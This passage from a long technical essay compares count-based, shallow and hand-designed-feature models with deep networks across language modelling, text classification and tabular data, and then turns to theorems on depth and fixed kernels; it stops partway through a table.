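Goodman's models group words into classes, so seeing "party on Wednesday" makes "party on Tuesday" more likely if both days are in the same class. Each word belongs to only one class at a time, so "Tuesday" can share either everything with "Wednesday" or nothing. Word vectors allow partial sharing, because a word's vector can be close to those of different words in different respects.

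With 100,000 words of training text, the full combination had half the perplexity of a Katz trigram model, and with 284 million words its perplexity was 41% lower. Even on the largest training set, moving from five-word to six-word sequences saved only 0.02 bits per word, and a seventh word saved another 0.01. The benefit of word classes fell from about 0.2 bits per word on the smallest training set to about 0.1 on the largest.

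Goodman also tested his count models on the data that Bengio and colleagues had used for an earlier version of their network, published in 2000. Their trigram baseline had a perplexity of 348. Kneser-Ney smoothing alone lowered that to 316, and an elaborate model with word classes reached 254.6, slightly better than the best network's 258. Goodman called the difference meaningless. He still thought the network's results were very good, because its predictions had been averaged with those of a weak trigram model and would probably have improved with a better one. On a small corpus, careful counting could match a small network, but only with a great deal of engineering. Goodman doubted that such complicated models were worthwhile, and he argued that further language modelling research was unlikely to make speech recognisers noticeably more accurate.

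Another approach was to keep the model simple and count more text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with up to 300 billion stored n-grams. It introduced a method called Stupid Backoff, which doesn't discount counts. When a sequence is missing, the method uses the relative frequency of a shorter one, multiplied by a constant. Its results approached those of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the training text grew. More text can therefore make up for cruder smoothing, but a larger table still stores only exact strings.

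### The One Billion Word benchmark

Count-based models and neural networks remained difficult to compare because researchers used different texts and vocabularies. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a shared training set of about 0.8 billion words, with a vocabulary of 793,471. It compared n-gram models with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a hidden state forward, so their context has no fixed length.

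Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba (2014), in *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation*, then pushed counts much further on the same data. Their model counts n-grams together with skip-grams, which are sequences with a gap. In "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", one skip-gram for predicting "dog" consists of "brown", a gap of two words, and "over the lazy". Each feature i that is present in the context contributes to the score of every word w that has followed it:

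score(w) = Σᵢ e^A(i, w) · C(i, w) / C(i)

The fraction is a relative frequency. The model learns the correction A(i, w) by gradient descent from facts such as how often the feature occurred. Dividing by the total over all words gives probabilities.

| Model | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Stupid Backoff, 5-gram | 1.1 billion | 87.9 |
| Katz, 5-gram | 1.7 billion | 79.9 |
| Kneser-Ney, 5-gram | 1.8 billion | 67.6 |
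| Skip-gram counts with learned corrections | 33 billion | 52.9 |
| Recurrent network combined with n-gram features (2013) | 20 billion | 51.3 |
| Skip-gram counts and that network, mixed | | 41.3 |
| Larger recurrent network (2016) | about 1 billion | 30.0 |

The best count model came within 3% of the best network of 2013 and trained in a tenth of the time. That network ran alongside a model that used n-gram features from the preceding nine words, so its result didn't come from a network alone.

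The skip-gram model and the network had similar perplexities but made different predictions. Mixing them lowered perplexity by about 20%, so each must have given high probability to words that the other predicted badly. Shazeer and colleagues also mixed their method, restricted to ordinary n-grams, with a Kneser-Ney model. This lowered perplexity by only about 1%, so those two models captured nearly the same information. Unlike Fisher vectors, which had added almost nothing to a deep network in vision, the skip-gram counts contained information that the language network of the time had missed.

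The tie lasted little more than a year. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) reports a perplexity of 30.0 for a single recurrent network with about a billion parameters, and 23.7 for a combination of several models. The single network needed about 0.8 fewer bits per word than the skip-gram counts, with a thirtieth of their parameters. The benchmark may even have favored counts, because its sentences are released in random order. A model cannot learn anything from the previous sentence, so a network gains little from its ability to use long contexts.

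### Counting sequences of any length

Neural language models later trained on trillions of tokens, but for years nobody gave a count model that much text and let it use long sequences. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) did both by indexing 5 trillion tokens and removing the limit on n-gram length.

A table of all long sequences would be too large to store. A table of five-token sequences alone would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues instead used a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a sequence next to one another in the list. A program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the search range, then calculate the count from their places in the list. Each count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the index for 1.4 trillion tokens fits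 in 10 terabytes.

To predict the next token, the model finds the longest sequence at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the corpus. It then counts which tokens followed that sequence in the corpus. Suppose the last six tokens of a prompt never occur in the corpus as a sequence, but the last five occur 40 times and are followed by "the" 30 times. The model gives "the" a probability of 0.75 and gives zero to any token that never followed those five.

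This rule differs from ordinary back-off, which shortens the context separately for each candidate word until it finds a sequence that includes the candidate. Different candidates can then have different contexts, so the model has to adjust their probabilities to add up to one. Infini-gram uses one context for all candidates, so its probabilities already add up to one. But perplexity becomes infinite if the model gives even one actual next token a probability of zero, so Liu and colleagues measured accuracy instead. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half.

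Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on documents from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, using counts from 360 billion tokens of its training portion. They first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, because otherwise the model could have copied the test documents. Infini-gram predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a five-gram model on the same data. When the matched context and the predicted token together were at least 16 tokens long, accuracy was above 75%. Goodman had found almost no benefit beyond seven words, but he had a thousandth as much text, in which longer matches are rare.

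Infini-gram is good at completing set phrases, names such as "Trinity College", and long words split into several tokens, once it has the first part. It is poor at recalling facts, for example at producing the first token of a name. The cat-and-dog problem remains with a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, because a question worded in a new way has no long match there, even if the corpus states the answer many times in other words.

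Mixing Infini-gram with neural models lowered their perplexity in every case that Liu and colleagues tried on the Pile. The combined probability is λ times the count estimate plus (1 − λ) times the network's estimate, where λ depends on whether the corpus offers only one possible continuation. The perplexity of Meta's 70-billion-parameter transformer, Llama-2 70B, fell from 4.65 to 4.20 with counts from the Pile and to 3.95 with counts from 1.8 trillion tokens. With the larger set of counts, the 13-billion-parameter version reached 4.42, which is lower than the 70-billion-parameter version's perplexity without counts.

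Some of these gains may arise only because the counts include text that the network was not trained on. GPT-J is a better test because it was trained on the Pile, the same collection that supplied the counts. Its perplexity still fell from 6.51 to 5.85, so the counts preserved something that the network had not retained, probably the exact wording of recurring passages. The gains were smaller for larger networks in the same family.

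Lower perplexity didn't mean that the combination generated better text. In preliminary experiments on open-ended generation, the counts sometimes produced a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic. During generation, a mistake becomes part of the context for everything that follows. An odd prediction does less harm when a model is predicting human text, because it affects the score on only that token and the next prediction starts from the true text.

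More recent designs put the lookup inside the network. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2026) added a large table of vectors for short token sequences to a transformer. The network looks up the vectors for the latest two or three tokens and scales them according to its hidden state before adding them in. It performed better than a network without the table that had the same total number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The table contains learned vectors rather than counts, so this result is evidence that exact lookup is an efficient part of a network, but it doesn't show that lookup can replace the network.

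### Hand-designed features for tagging and parsing

Other language tasks involve analyzing a sentence instead of predicting the next word. A part-of-speech tagger, for example, labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For decades such systems, like the vision pipelines, applied a linear classifier to features that people designed. A tagger's features might record whether a word ends in "-ing", whether it starts with a capital letter, and which tag the previous word received.

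Collobert, Weston and colleagues tried to do without this work in *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch* (2011). They applied much the same network to four tasks. Like Bengio's network, it looked up a vector for each word, and it then passed the vectors through a few more layers. The tasks were tagging; chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases; finding the names of people, places and organisations; and labelling semantic roles, which means identifying who did what to whom. The figures are percentages that measure accuracy for tagging and a combination of precision and completeness for the other tasks.

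| Task | Best systems with hand-designed features | Network, labelled text only | Network, word vectors from unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.24 | 96.37 | 97.20 |
| Chunking | 94.29 | 90.33 | 93.63 |
| Finding names | 89.31 | 81.47 | 88.67 |
| Semantic roles | 77.92 | 70.99 | 74.15 |

When the network was trained on only the labelled text, hand-designed features built from people's knowledge of language beat it on every task, by almost eight points on names. Training its word vectors on 852 million words of unlabelled text nearly closed the gap on three of the tasks. The comparison between Fisher vectors and pre-trained networks on PASCAL did not include a network trained without the extra data.

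Hand-designed features also still helped when added to the network. When Collobert and colleagues gave it word endings for tagging and a list of known names for name recognition, it slightly outperformed the earlier systems on both tasks.

Hand-designed features had become a problem in parsing. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. One common type reads the sentence from left to right and at each step either adds the next word to a stack or links two words already there. The classifier that made this choice used millions of yes-or-no features, many of them combinations such as "the top word on the stack is 'good' and the next word is a noun". People had to choose which kinds of combination to include, and most individual combinations were rare in the training data, so the classifier had the same sparsity problem as n-gram models.

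*A Fast and Accurate Dependency Parser using Neural Networks* (Chen and Manning, 2014) replaced these combinations with vectors for words, tags and link types, and a single hidden layer that learned how to combine them. The parser linked 92.2% of the words in a standard English test to the right word, about two percentage points more than comparable parsers with hand-designed features. It also processed more than 1,000 sentences per second, because it avoided the work of assembling features, which took up most of older parsers' time. Hinton and colleagues had argued in 1986 that a learning procedure should find the useful combinations, and the hidden layer did this. The parser was again a shallow model, although later parsers with deeper networks were more accurate.

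### Text classification with a nearly linear model

On some tasks, a model with no hidden nonlinearity performed about as well as deep networks. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, which assigns a text to one of several classes. It learns a short vector for each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages the vectors over the text, and applies a linear classifier to the average. Each word therefore adds to a class's score the dot product of the word's learned vector and the class's learned vector, divided by the number of items in the average.

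fastText, using vectors of only ten numbers, assigned news articles to four topics with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a convolutional network of up to 29 layers that read the text letter by letter. Both classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 95.7% accuracy. The deep network was better at predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews, with 63.0% accuracy to fastText's 60.2%. Training fastText took seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the deep network took hours on a graphics card.

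These tasks require little of what makes language hard. A topic classifier can recognise a sports report from "striker" and "penalty" wherever they occur, and most reviews contain several words that reveal the verdict. FastText's averaging discards word order except within pairs, so it cannot determine who did what to whom in a long sentence, but a news topic seldom depends on that. Choosing among four topics takes at most two bits of information per article, whereas a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of words at every position, and grammar, facts and earlier sentences can all affect the choice.

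Even on classification, the tie depended on the deep networks having learned only from the labelled texts. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, first trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles and then adapted it to each task. It misclassified 5.0% of the news articles, compared with fastText's 7.5%, and predicted the wrong star rating for 30.0% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 36.1%. By predicting the next word, the network had learned things about language that helped with classification and that the other networks had not learned from the labelled texts alone.

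## How much decades of failure can prove

In both vision and language, people spent decades designing features or counting words, and deep networks then did better. Many readers of this history conclude that simple models can't capture what deep networks capture. The argument has three premises:

1. For decades, many able people tried to design good features for images and text, or to get them cheaply from counts.
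2. Neural networks that learned their own features overtook these systems in accuracy.
3. If a simple model could capture what the networks capture, those people would probably have found it.
4. Therefore, probably no simple model can.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) opens with a version of the first two premises. It lists SIFT and HOG, grammar-based language processing, and the opening libraries of game-playing programs as hand-made components that learned ones replaced. The paper uses this history to motivate one more replacement, and doesn't claim that there is anything simple models can't do.

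The contest results and benchmarks support the first two premises well, although in language some of the networks that beat count-based models had only one hidden layer. For the models people tried, it is also fairly safe to infer a difference in representations from the difference in accuracy. Chatfield and colleagues used the same linear classifier on Fisher vectors and on network features, so the accuracy gap they measured came from the features. The third premise is the doubtful one, because it extends the conclusion to models nobody tried.

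A short calculation shows how much depends on it. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that a good enough simple model exists, and let q be the chance that the search would find it if it does. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Starting from p = 0.5, the failure of a thorough search with q = 0.9 lowers the probability that such a model exists to 9%. With q = 0.5 the probability falls only to 33%, and with q = 0.2 to 44%. So the number of years matters less than whether the searchers had the means to find such a model and looked in the right places.

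### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

The best-known statement about this history is a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that use computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing power, so they add their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, then progress levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the ones built on human knowledge.

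Sutton's examples include several winners that were not deep networks. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves and used little learning. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, hidden Markov models beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of unobserved states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of unlimited computation, and he doesn't require the learner to have many layers.

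Sutton's lesson therefore counts against hand-designed features such as SIFT, which he lists among the methods the field has discarded, but not against shallow models or fixed kernels as such. An n-gram model contains almost no linguistic knowledge and improves with more text and computation, so by Sutton's standard it is a general method. The implication for human-interpretable models is mixed. Sutton believes that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, which counts against a model built from concepts that people choose in advance. A model that learns its own concepts and turns out to be readable would not conflict with anything he wrote.

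The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that deep learning moves human knowledge elsewhere instead of removing it. People designed convolution so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in the frame. They also label the data and, for most new problems, choose the architecture and training procedure. His example is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to recognise a surface's colour under varying light. Engineers could build in a stage for this or collect enough labelled pictures to teach it, and Brooks counts both as building in human knowledge. He wants comparisons to include the total cost of a solution, with computation and electricity counted.

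If Brooks is right, both groups of vision researchers relied on human knowledge, but one put it into the features and the other put it into the architecture and the labels. The second approach worked much better. That is still a strong result, but it leaves open whether people could put the same knowledge into a simpler learner. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks have convolution and some invariances built in, so he and Brooks disagree less about the facts than about how much such choices matter.

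DeLong (2025, *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*) accepts Sutton's account of the past seventy years but asks which problems it covers and what people should do about the rest. For about twenty years, the standard example of a problem it did not cover was prediction from tabular data.

### Why people might have missed a simple model

By the same argument, someone in 2011 could have concluded that neural networks probably couldn't learn good features for photographs. Rumelhart and colleagues had published their account of backpropagation 25 years earlier, in 1986, and hand-designed features still led the ImageNet contest. AlexNet, which won the contest in 2012, still learned by backpropagation, but it had far more labelled pictures and faster hardware than earlier networks. The earlier disappointments showed what networks could do with little data and slow machines, and people wrongly took them as evidence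 of a limit on the method.

Simple methods may be in a similar position now, because few people have worked on them since 2012. Sutton himself says that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other. When researchers returned to an old method, they usually improved it, as Chatfield and colleagues did with Fisher vectors and Liu and colleagues did with n-grams. Neither improvement closed the gap to deep networks, but both show that a method's older scores are not a reliable measure of its limits.

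When researchers designed SIFT and HOG, they also had no good network to learn from. They worked from intuition and what was known about the visual cortex. Today a researcher can train a deep network, examine what it represents, and use it as a target for a simpler model. Nobody tried this in the decades before 2012, so the failures of those decades are weak evidence about its chance of success.

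A failed search covers only the models that people thought of, so it can't rule out every model in a class. Only a proof can do that, and a proof needs an exact definition of the class.

### What the breadth of the failures adds

The argument is stronger because such varied methods fell behind. The vision methods included histograms of gradients, visual words, Fisher vectors and templates with movable parts. The language methods included n-grams, word classes and the hand-designed features of taggers and parsers. If each had failed for its own reason, such as a poorly chosen patch size or too little text, we would expect some to recover once people fixed the problem. Instead, gains shrank as people refined the methods, both in Goodman's n-gram models and in the PASCAL contest.

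Suppose "a simple model would be enough" is a single hypothesis about both fields, with p = 0.5, and each field's search has an independent q of 0.5. Two failures then lower the probability from 50% to 20%. The true figure should be higher because the searches were not independent. Both fields lacked the same computers, and researchers in both left the same alternatives unexplored when deep networks succeeded.

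Nearly all the methods in this record also fixed in advance which differences between inputs would matter, so the history is good evidence against hand-designed features for images and text. It is weak evidence about shallow models, which learn their features and did well in several of the language comparisons. It is also weak evidence about fixed kernels and human-interpretable models, because few people tried them on these problems at full scale.

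### Tree ensembles on tables

A table of hospital patients might have columns for age, blood pressure, sex and postcode. For two decades, the best predictors for data like this were ensembles of decision trees. A random forest grows many trees on random samples of the data and averages them. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x)

Here hₘ is a tree fitted to the errors that remain after the first m − 1 trees, and η is a small constant. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs of this type.

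One small tree is a human-interpretable model, but a sum of several hundred is not, and is closer to a shallow model. Each tree assigns each row of the table to one of its end points, called leaves, and the prediction adds up one number per tree. With 500 trees of 32 leaves each, the ensemble describes every row by 16,000 on/off units, of which 500 are on. These units form a learned distributed representation, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them, with no further layers.

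In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree ensembles with four deep networks on 45 datasets. They kept only real data with columns of different kinds, and left out datasets on which a linear model did nearly as well as other models. Training sets had at most 10,000 rows in the main experiments. For each method, they tried about 400 random combinations of settings per dataset. The tree ensembles were ahead at every amount of tuning. The gap was smaller when all columns were numerical, but it didn't disappear.

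They then altered the data to find out why. First they smoothed the training labels, replacing each with an average over similar rows. Light smoothing clearly lowered the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks'. The networks had apparently been missing the abrupt changes that smoothing removed. Trees can fit such changes because their predictions can jump from one value to another at any threshold.

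Useless columns were another cause. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when the researchers removed the less important half of the columns. Removing these columns narrowed the gap between the trees and the simpler networks, and adding columns of random noise widened it.

The last experiment rotated the data, which means replacing the columns with mixtures of them. With two columns, age and weight, a rotation by 45 degrees gives (age + weight)/√2 and (age − weight)/√2. No information is lost, since anyone can rotate the data back. Yet random rotations reversed the ranking, putting the networks ahead of the trees. A tree can test "age over 65" with one split, but after the rotation it needs many splits to approximate that boundary. The plainer networks performed about the same with or without rotation, because their first layer mixes all the columns anyway. Grinsztajn and colleagues connect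 this with a theorem by Andrew Ng. He proved that the number of examples needed by any learner unaffected by rotation grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

### How deep networks caught up

Before 2022, researchers had many times announced deep networks that beat tree-based models on tabular data, but Grinsztajn and colleagues note that most of these networks seemed to fail on new datasets. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, similarly reports that the advantage of deep methods sometimes shrank as researchers tested them on more datasets.

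Hollmann and colleagues published a network called TabPFN in *Nature* in January 2025. They generated about 100 million artificial tables, hid some of the answers in each, and trained a transformer to fill them in from the other rows. For a new table, TabPFN takes in all the labelled rows at once and predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. On classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. When both were tuned, TabPFN scored 0.952 and CatBoost 0.822. These scores run from 0 for the worst method on each dataset to 1 for the best, so the difference in actual predictions could be much smaller.

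*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public ranking of methods on 51 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,053. The ranking depended on the procedure. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost came first. When the team averaged the predictions of several tuned versions of each method, the top three were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and the tree ensemble LightGBM. Some members of the team had developed neural models in the comparison. The team calls the contest between trees and deep learning a "false dichotomy", because mixtures of both did better than either.

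*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) describes a later benchmark, BeyondArena, that added larger datasets and harder kinds of test, such as predicting for a hospital that isn't in the training data. On this benchmark, pre-trained networks like TabPFN led on small tables, but trees and conventional deep networks still led on large tables and on data from unseen groups. The result for large tables partly reflects compute and design limits, because the researchers ran two of the three pre-trained networks only up to 100,000 training rows and substituted a default random forest's scores beyond that.

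*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings for October 2026, along with those of its own network. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a method with a 400-point lead should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. Ratings on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

| Method | Type | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | pre-trained network | 1,781 | 1,274 |
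| Causilo | pre-trained network | 1,780 | 1,329 |
| TabAbax | pre-trained network | 1,676 | 1,238 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | pre-trained network | 1,577 | 1,176 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | tree ensemble | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | tree ensemble | 1,359 | 1,113 |

At these ratings, TabFM should beat LightGBM on about 89% of TabArena's datasets, and Causilo should beat LightGBM on about 74% of BeyondArena's. So deep networks now lead on typical tables, but trees remain competitive on a substantial minority.

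These events directly test the argument from history, with the roles reversed. In 2022, trees had led for most of two decades, and many able people had tried and failed to build a network that reliably beat them. The same argument would have implied that deep networks probably couldn't do it. That conclusion was proved wrong within three years. The earlier attempts had failed because nobody had yet pre-trained a large enough network on enough artificial tables. A similar idea might let a simple model match deep networks on images, although no simple model has made such a comeback on ImageNet since 2012.

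The new networks also fit Brooks's account. When Hollmann and colleagues designed the process that generates the artificial tables, they included small neural networks, decision trees and missing values. Cheng and colleagues improved this process without changing the network, and gained 228 Elo points on TabArena's regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. Their changes to the architecture added another 108. On classification, the architecture changes added more than the improved process did, 64 points compared with 12.

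Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, who examined several networks of this type. The networks had different designs but reached similar accuracy, and many of their later layers did little. They produced their answers by simply comparing the new row with the labelled ones, which resembles a kernel method applied to learned features. Much of the benefit of depth may therefore come from how these networks represent a row before comparing it with others.

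### What separates tables from images and text

The columns of a table are already features. Someone decided that age and blood pressure were worth recording, and each means something on its own. The rotation experiment shows how much trees rely on this. They did best with the columns people had chosen, and lost their lead when rotation mixed the same information across columns. In a photograph, no single pixel shows whether there is a wheel, so the learner has to construct that feature from thousands of pixels.

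Tables also gave networks less to learn from. A word means much the same thing in most documents, so a network can learn about it from billions of sentences and apply what it learned to a new task. Hollmann and colleagues point out that the same number can mean different things in two tables, such as a chemical property in one and a temperature in the other. Most tables are also small. On OpenML, a popular site for sharing them, 76% have fewer than 10,000 rows. For years a network for tables had to start from scratch on a few thousand examples. Networks lost to hand-designed features under the same condition in the tagging experiments of Collobert and colleagues.

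The success of tree-based models on tabular data is therefore compatible with the failure of hand-designed features on images and text. A learner without many layers can do very well when its inputs are meaningful quantities, but nobody has managed to specify those quantities for photographs and sentences.

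## What theorems say about depth and learned features

A theorem can rule out a whole class of models, which the historical record cannot do. Theorems about simple models address three questions: whether a model can express a given function at all, whether it can do so at a reasonable size, and whether training can find the right weights from a reasonable number of examples. Shallow networks can express almost any function, so the case for depth and feature learning depends on size and training.

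### Universal approximation

In 1989, George Cybenko proved that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube as closely as one likes (recounted in Telgarsky, 2015, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*).

The case of a single input shows why. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z), where z is the unit's weighted sum. A ReLU's graph is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, so adding a ReLU to a sum bends the sum's graph at one point. To approximate a curve, we can mark points along it, join them with straight lines, and use one unit for each bend.

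Cybenko's theorem puts no useful limit on how many units a network needs to approximate a function. Dividing the range of each input into ten steps gives 10ᵈ cells for d inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, which gives 10³⁰⁷² cells, so a network that needed even one unit per cell would be impossibly large. Many functions need far fewer units, but continuity alone doesn't guarantee that. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training could find them.

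Universal approximation also concerns only input-output functions, so a shallow network that matched a deep network's outputs might still represent the input differently.

### Sawtooth functions and the value of a second layer

Telgarsky's example of a function that is cheap for deep networks and expensive for shallow ones starts with the tent map:

T(x) = 2x for x between 0 and ½, and T(x) = 2 − 2x for x between ½ and 1

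The graph of T is a single triangle. T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x moves from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x moves from ½ to 1, so applying T to its own output gives one complete triangle over each half. Each further application doubles the number of triangles, so k applications give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks and 2ᵏ straight pieces.

Two ReLUs are enough to compute the tent map on [0, 1], because T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). Feeding one function into another can multiply their straight pieces, and each extra copy of the tent map doubles the number. A deep network can therefore stack 20 copies, using 40 units, to produce 1,048,576 pieces. A network with one hidden layer only adds its units' outputs together. Each unit adds at most one bend, so m units produce at most m + 1 pieces, and the network needs at least 1,048,575 units to draw the same sawtooth.

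Intermediate depths also work. Ten applications of T give a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces, which a single layer of 1,024 units can compute. Stacking two such layers produces the full million pieces.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

Most of the reduction in network size comes from adding the second hidden layer. This sawtooth therefore strongly supports using more than one hidden layer, but only weakly supports using twenty instead of four.

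A smaller shallow network might still get the sawtooth roughly right. Telgarsky ruled this out by counting. Take n = 2ᵏ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1, as the sawtooth's values do. A function with m + 1 straight pieces can't cross the level ½ often, so it divides the line into at most 2(m + 1) stretches and predicts a single label throughout each. Stretches with one or two points account for at most 4(m + 1) points. All other points lie in stretches with three or more, where the labels alternate and the prediction doesn't, so at least a third of them are wrong. The share of errors is therefore at least

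(n − 4(m + 1)) / 3n

For k = 20, a network with 10,000 units in one layer gets at least 32% of the points wrong, and one with 100,000 units gets at least 20% wrong.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended this to greater depths. For every k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, while every network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units has an average error of at least 1/64. With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network has at least that error even with a million units. The review *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this to older theorems about logic circuits, in which shallow circuits need exponentially many gates to match deeper ones.

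The sawtooth depends on only one input. In 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved a separation between one hidden layer and two for functions of many inputs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, they used radial functions, which depend only on the input's distance from the origin. The gap in the number of units needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In the sawtooth example, a second layer reduces the number of units only to about twice the square root of the number needed with one layer.

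### Whether the hard functions are realistic

The sawtooth with k = 20 goes from 0 to 1 when its input changes by less than a millionth. Few people would expect the right label for a photograph to depend this sharply on its pixels. Telgarsky noted that the sawtooth's steepness is exactly 2ᵏ and that a statistical analysis based on steepness can erase the advantage of depth. He also called it a weakness that his result covers only a special family of functions.

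Depth's advantage also depends on how one measures size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm, which reflects how large the weights are, and proves that the norm needed for the sawtooth grows exponentially at every depth. By this measure, depth brings little or no benefit. The paper also considers a tent at most half as high. Its output never exceeds ½, so it never reaches the fold in the next copy, and stacking copies only shrinks the triangle. The million pieces appear only if every layer stretches its input.

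The number of units in a network means little unless we know what each unit can compute. Telgarsky mentions a theorem Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957, which shows that a three-layer network with on the order of d² units can exactly represent any continuous function of d inputs. However, those units need specially made fractal nonlinearities, which ordinary networks don't have.

Telgarsky's 2016 theorem also applies to sums of decision trees. An ensemble of 500 trees with 32 leaves each has only 15,500 thresholds, so it can't fit a sawtooth with a million pieces. Yet such ensembles were long the most accurate models for tabular data, so functions of the kind in the theorem must be rare there, or at least unimportant for accuracy. They may be more common in images and language, where objects and sentences have parts within parts, but the theorem isn't evidence of that. Zhao makes the same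 point and adds that the theorem doesn't show that training would find the compact deep network.

### The cost of fixed features

Another argument for the limits of fixed kernels concerns the number of examples they need rather than the number of units. Suppose each input consists of 100 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of four of them, such as x₃ · x₁₇ · x₄₂ · x₈₈. The learner doesn't know which of the 3,921,225 possible groups of four determines the label.

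With a fixed kernel, the prediction is a weighted sum of n functions K(x, xᵢ), one for each training example, and the labels affect only the weights. On random inputs, the products for any two different groups are uncorrelated, so the 3,921,225 products behave like perpendicular directions in space. Weighted sums of n functions span at most n dimensions. Since the kernel is the same whichever group the label depends on, the best such sum explains at most n / 3,921,225 of the variation in the labels, averaged over all the groups. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, that is 1.3%. Explaining half of the variation requires almost two million examples.

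The examples contain far more information than the kernel can use. A wrong group matches a random example's label half the time, so each example rules out about half of the wrong groups that remain. Thirty examples are almost certain to leave only the right group. The fixed kernel fails because the labels can't affect which interactions it represents.

The same bound applies to a linear predictor on any fixed list of p features, with p in place of n. This includes hand-designed features and random features, which are hidden units whose weights stay at their random starting values. But it only bounds the average over all groups. Someone who knew the right group could build it into the kernel and learn the task from a single example, so the theorem doesn't rule out success with hand-designed features based on good prior knowledge. It also doesn't apply to a kernel that changes during training,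 because the labels then help determine the functions it adds up.

A network trained by gradient descent doesn't automatically do better. No combination of fewer than four of the inputs is correlated with the label, so the errors give the network little guidance until it has found all four. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that gradient-based methods can't learn such products efficiently when they involve many inputs. Feature learning helps when partly correct features reduce the error.

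### One target, three learners

*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) constructs tasks of this kind. In its main example, the input is d independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The target function first computes √d hidden features z, each a weighted sum of the inputs. It then applies the polynomial P(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z) to each feature, adds the results with random weights, scales the sum to get a single number h, and outputs tanh(h).

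Song Mei and colleagues proved that a fixed-kernel method given about dᵏ examples, where d is the number of inputs, can learn only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree k in the inputs can express. This matches the count for groups of four, since the number of such groups also grows as d⁴.

A network with one hidden layer can learn the weights of the √d features, which takes about d × √d = d¹·⁵ examples. This leaves a problem with √d variables instead of d. A network with a second hidden layer can also learn h, which leaves a problem with one variable. For d = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the numbers of examples are as follows.

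| Learner | With a million examples | With more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | no better than guessing | quadratic part at 100 million, cubic part at a trillion |
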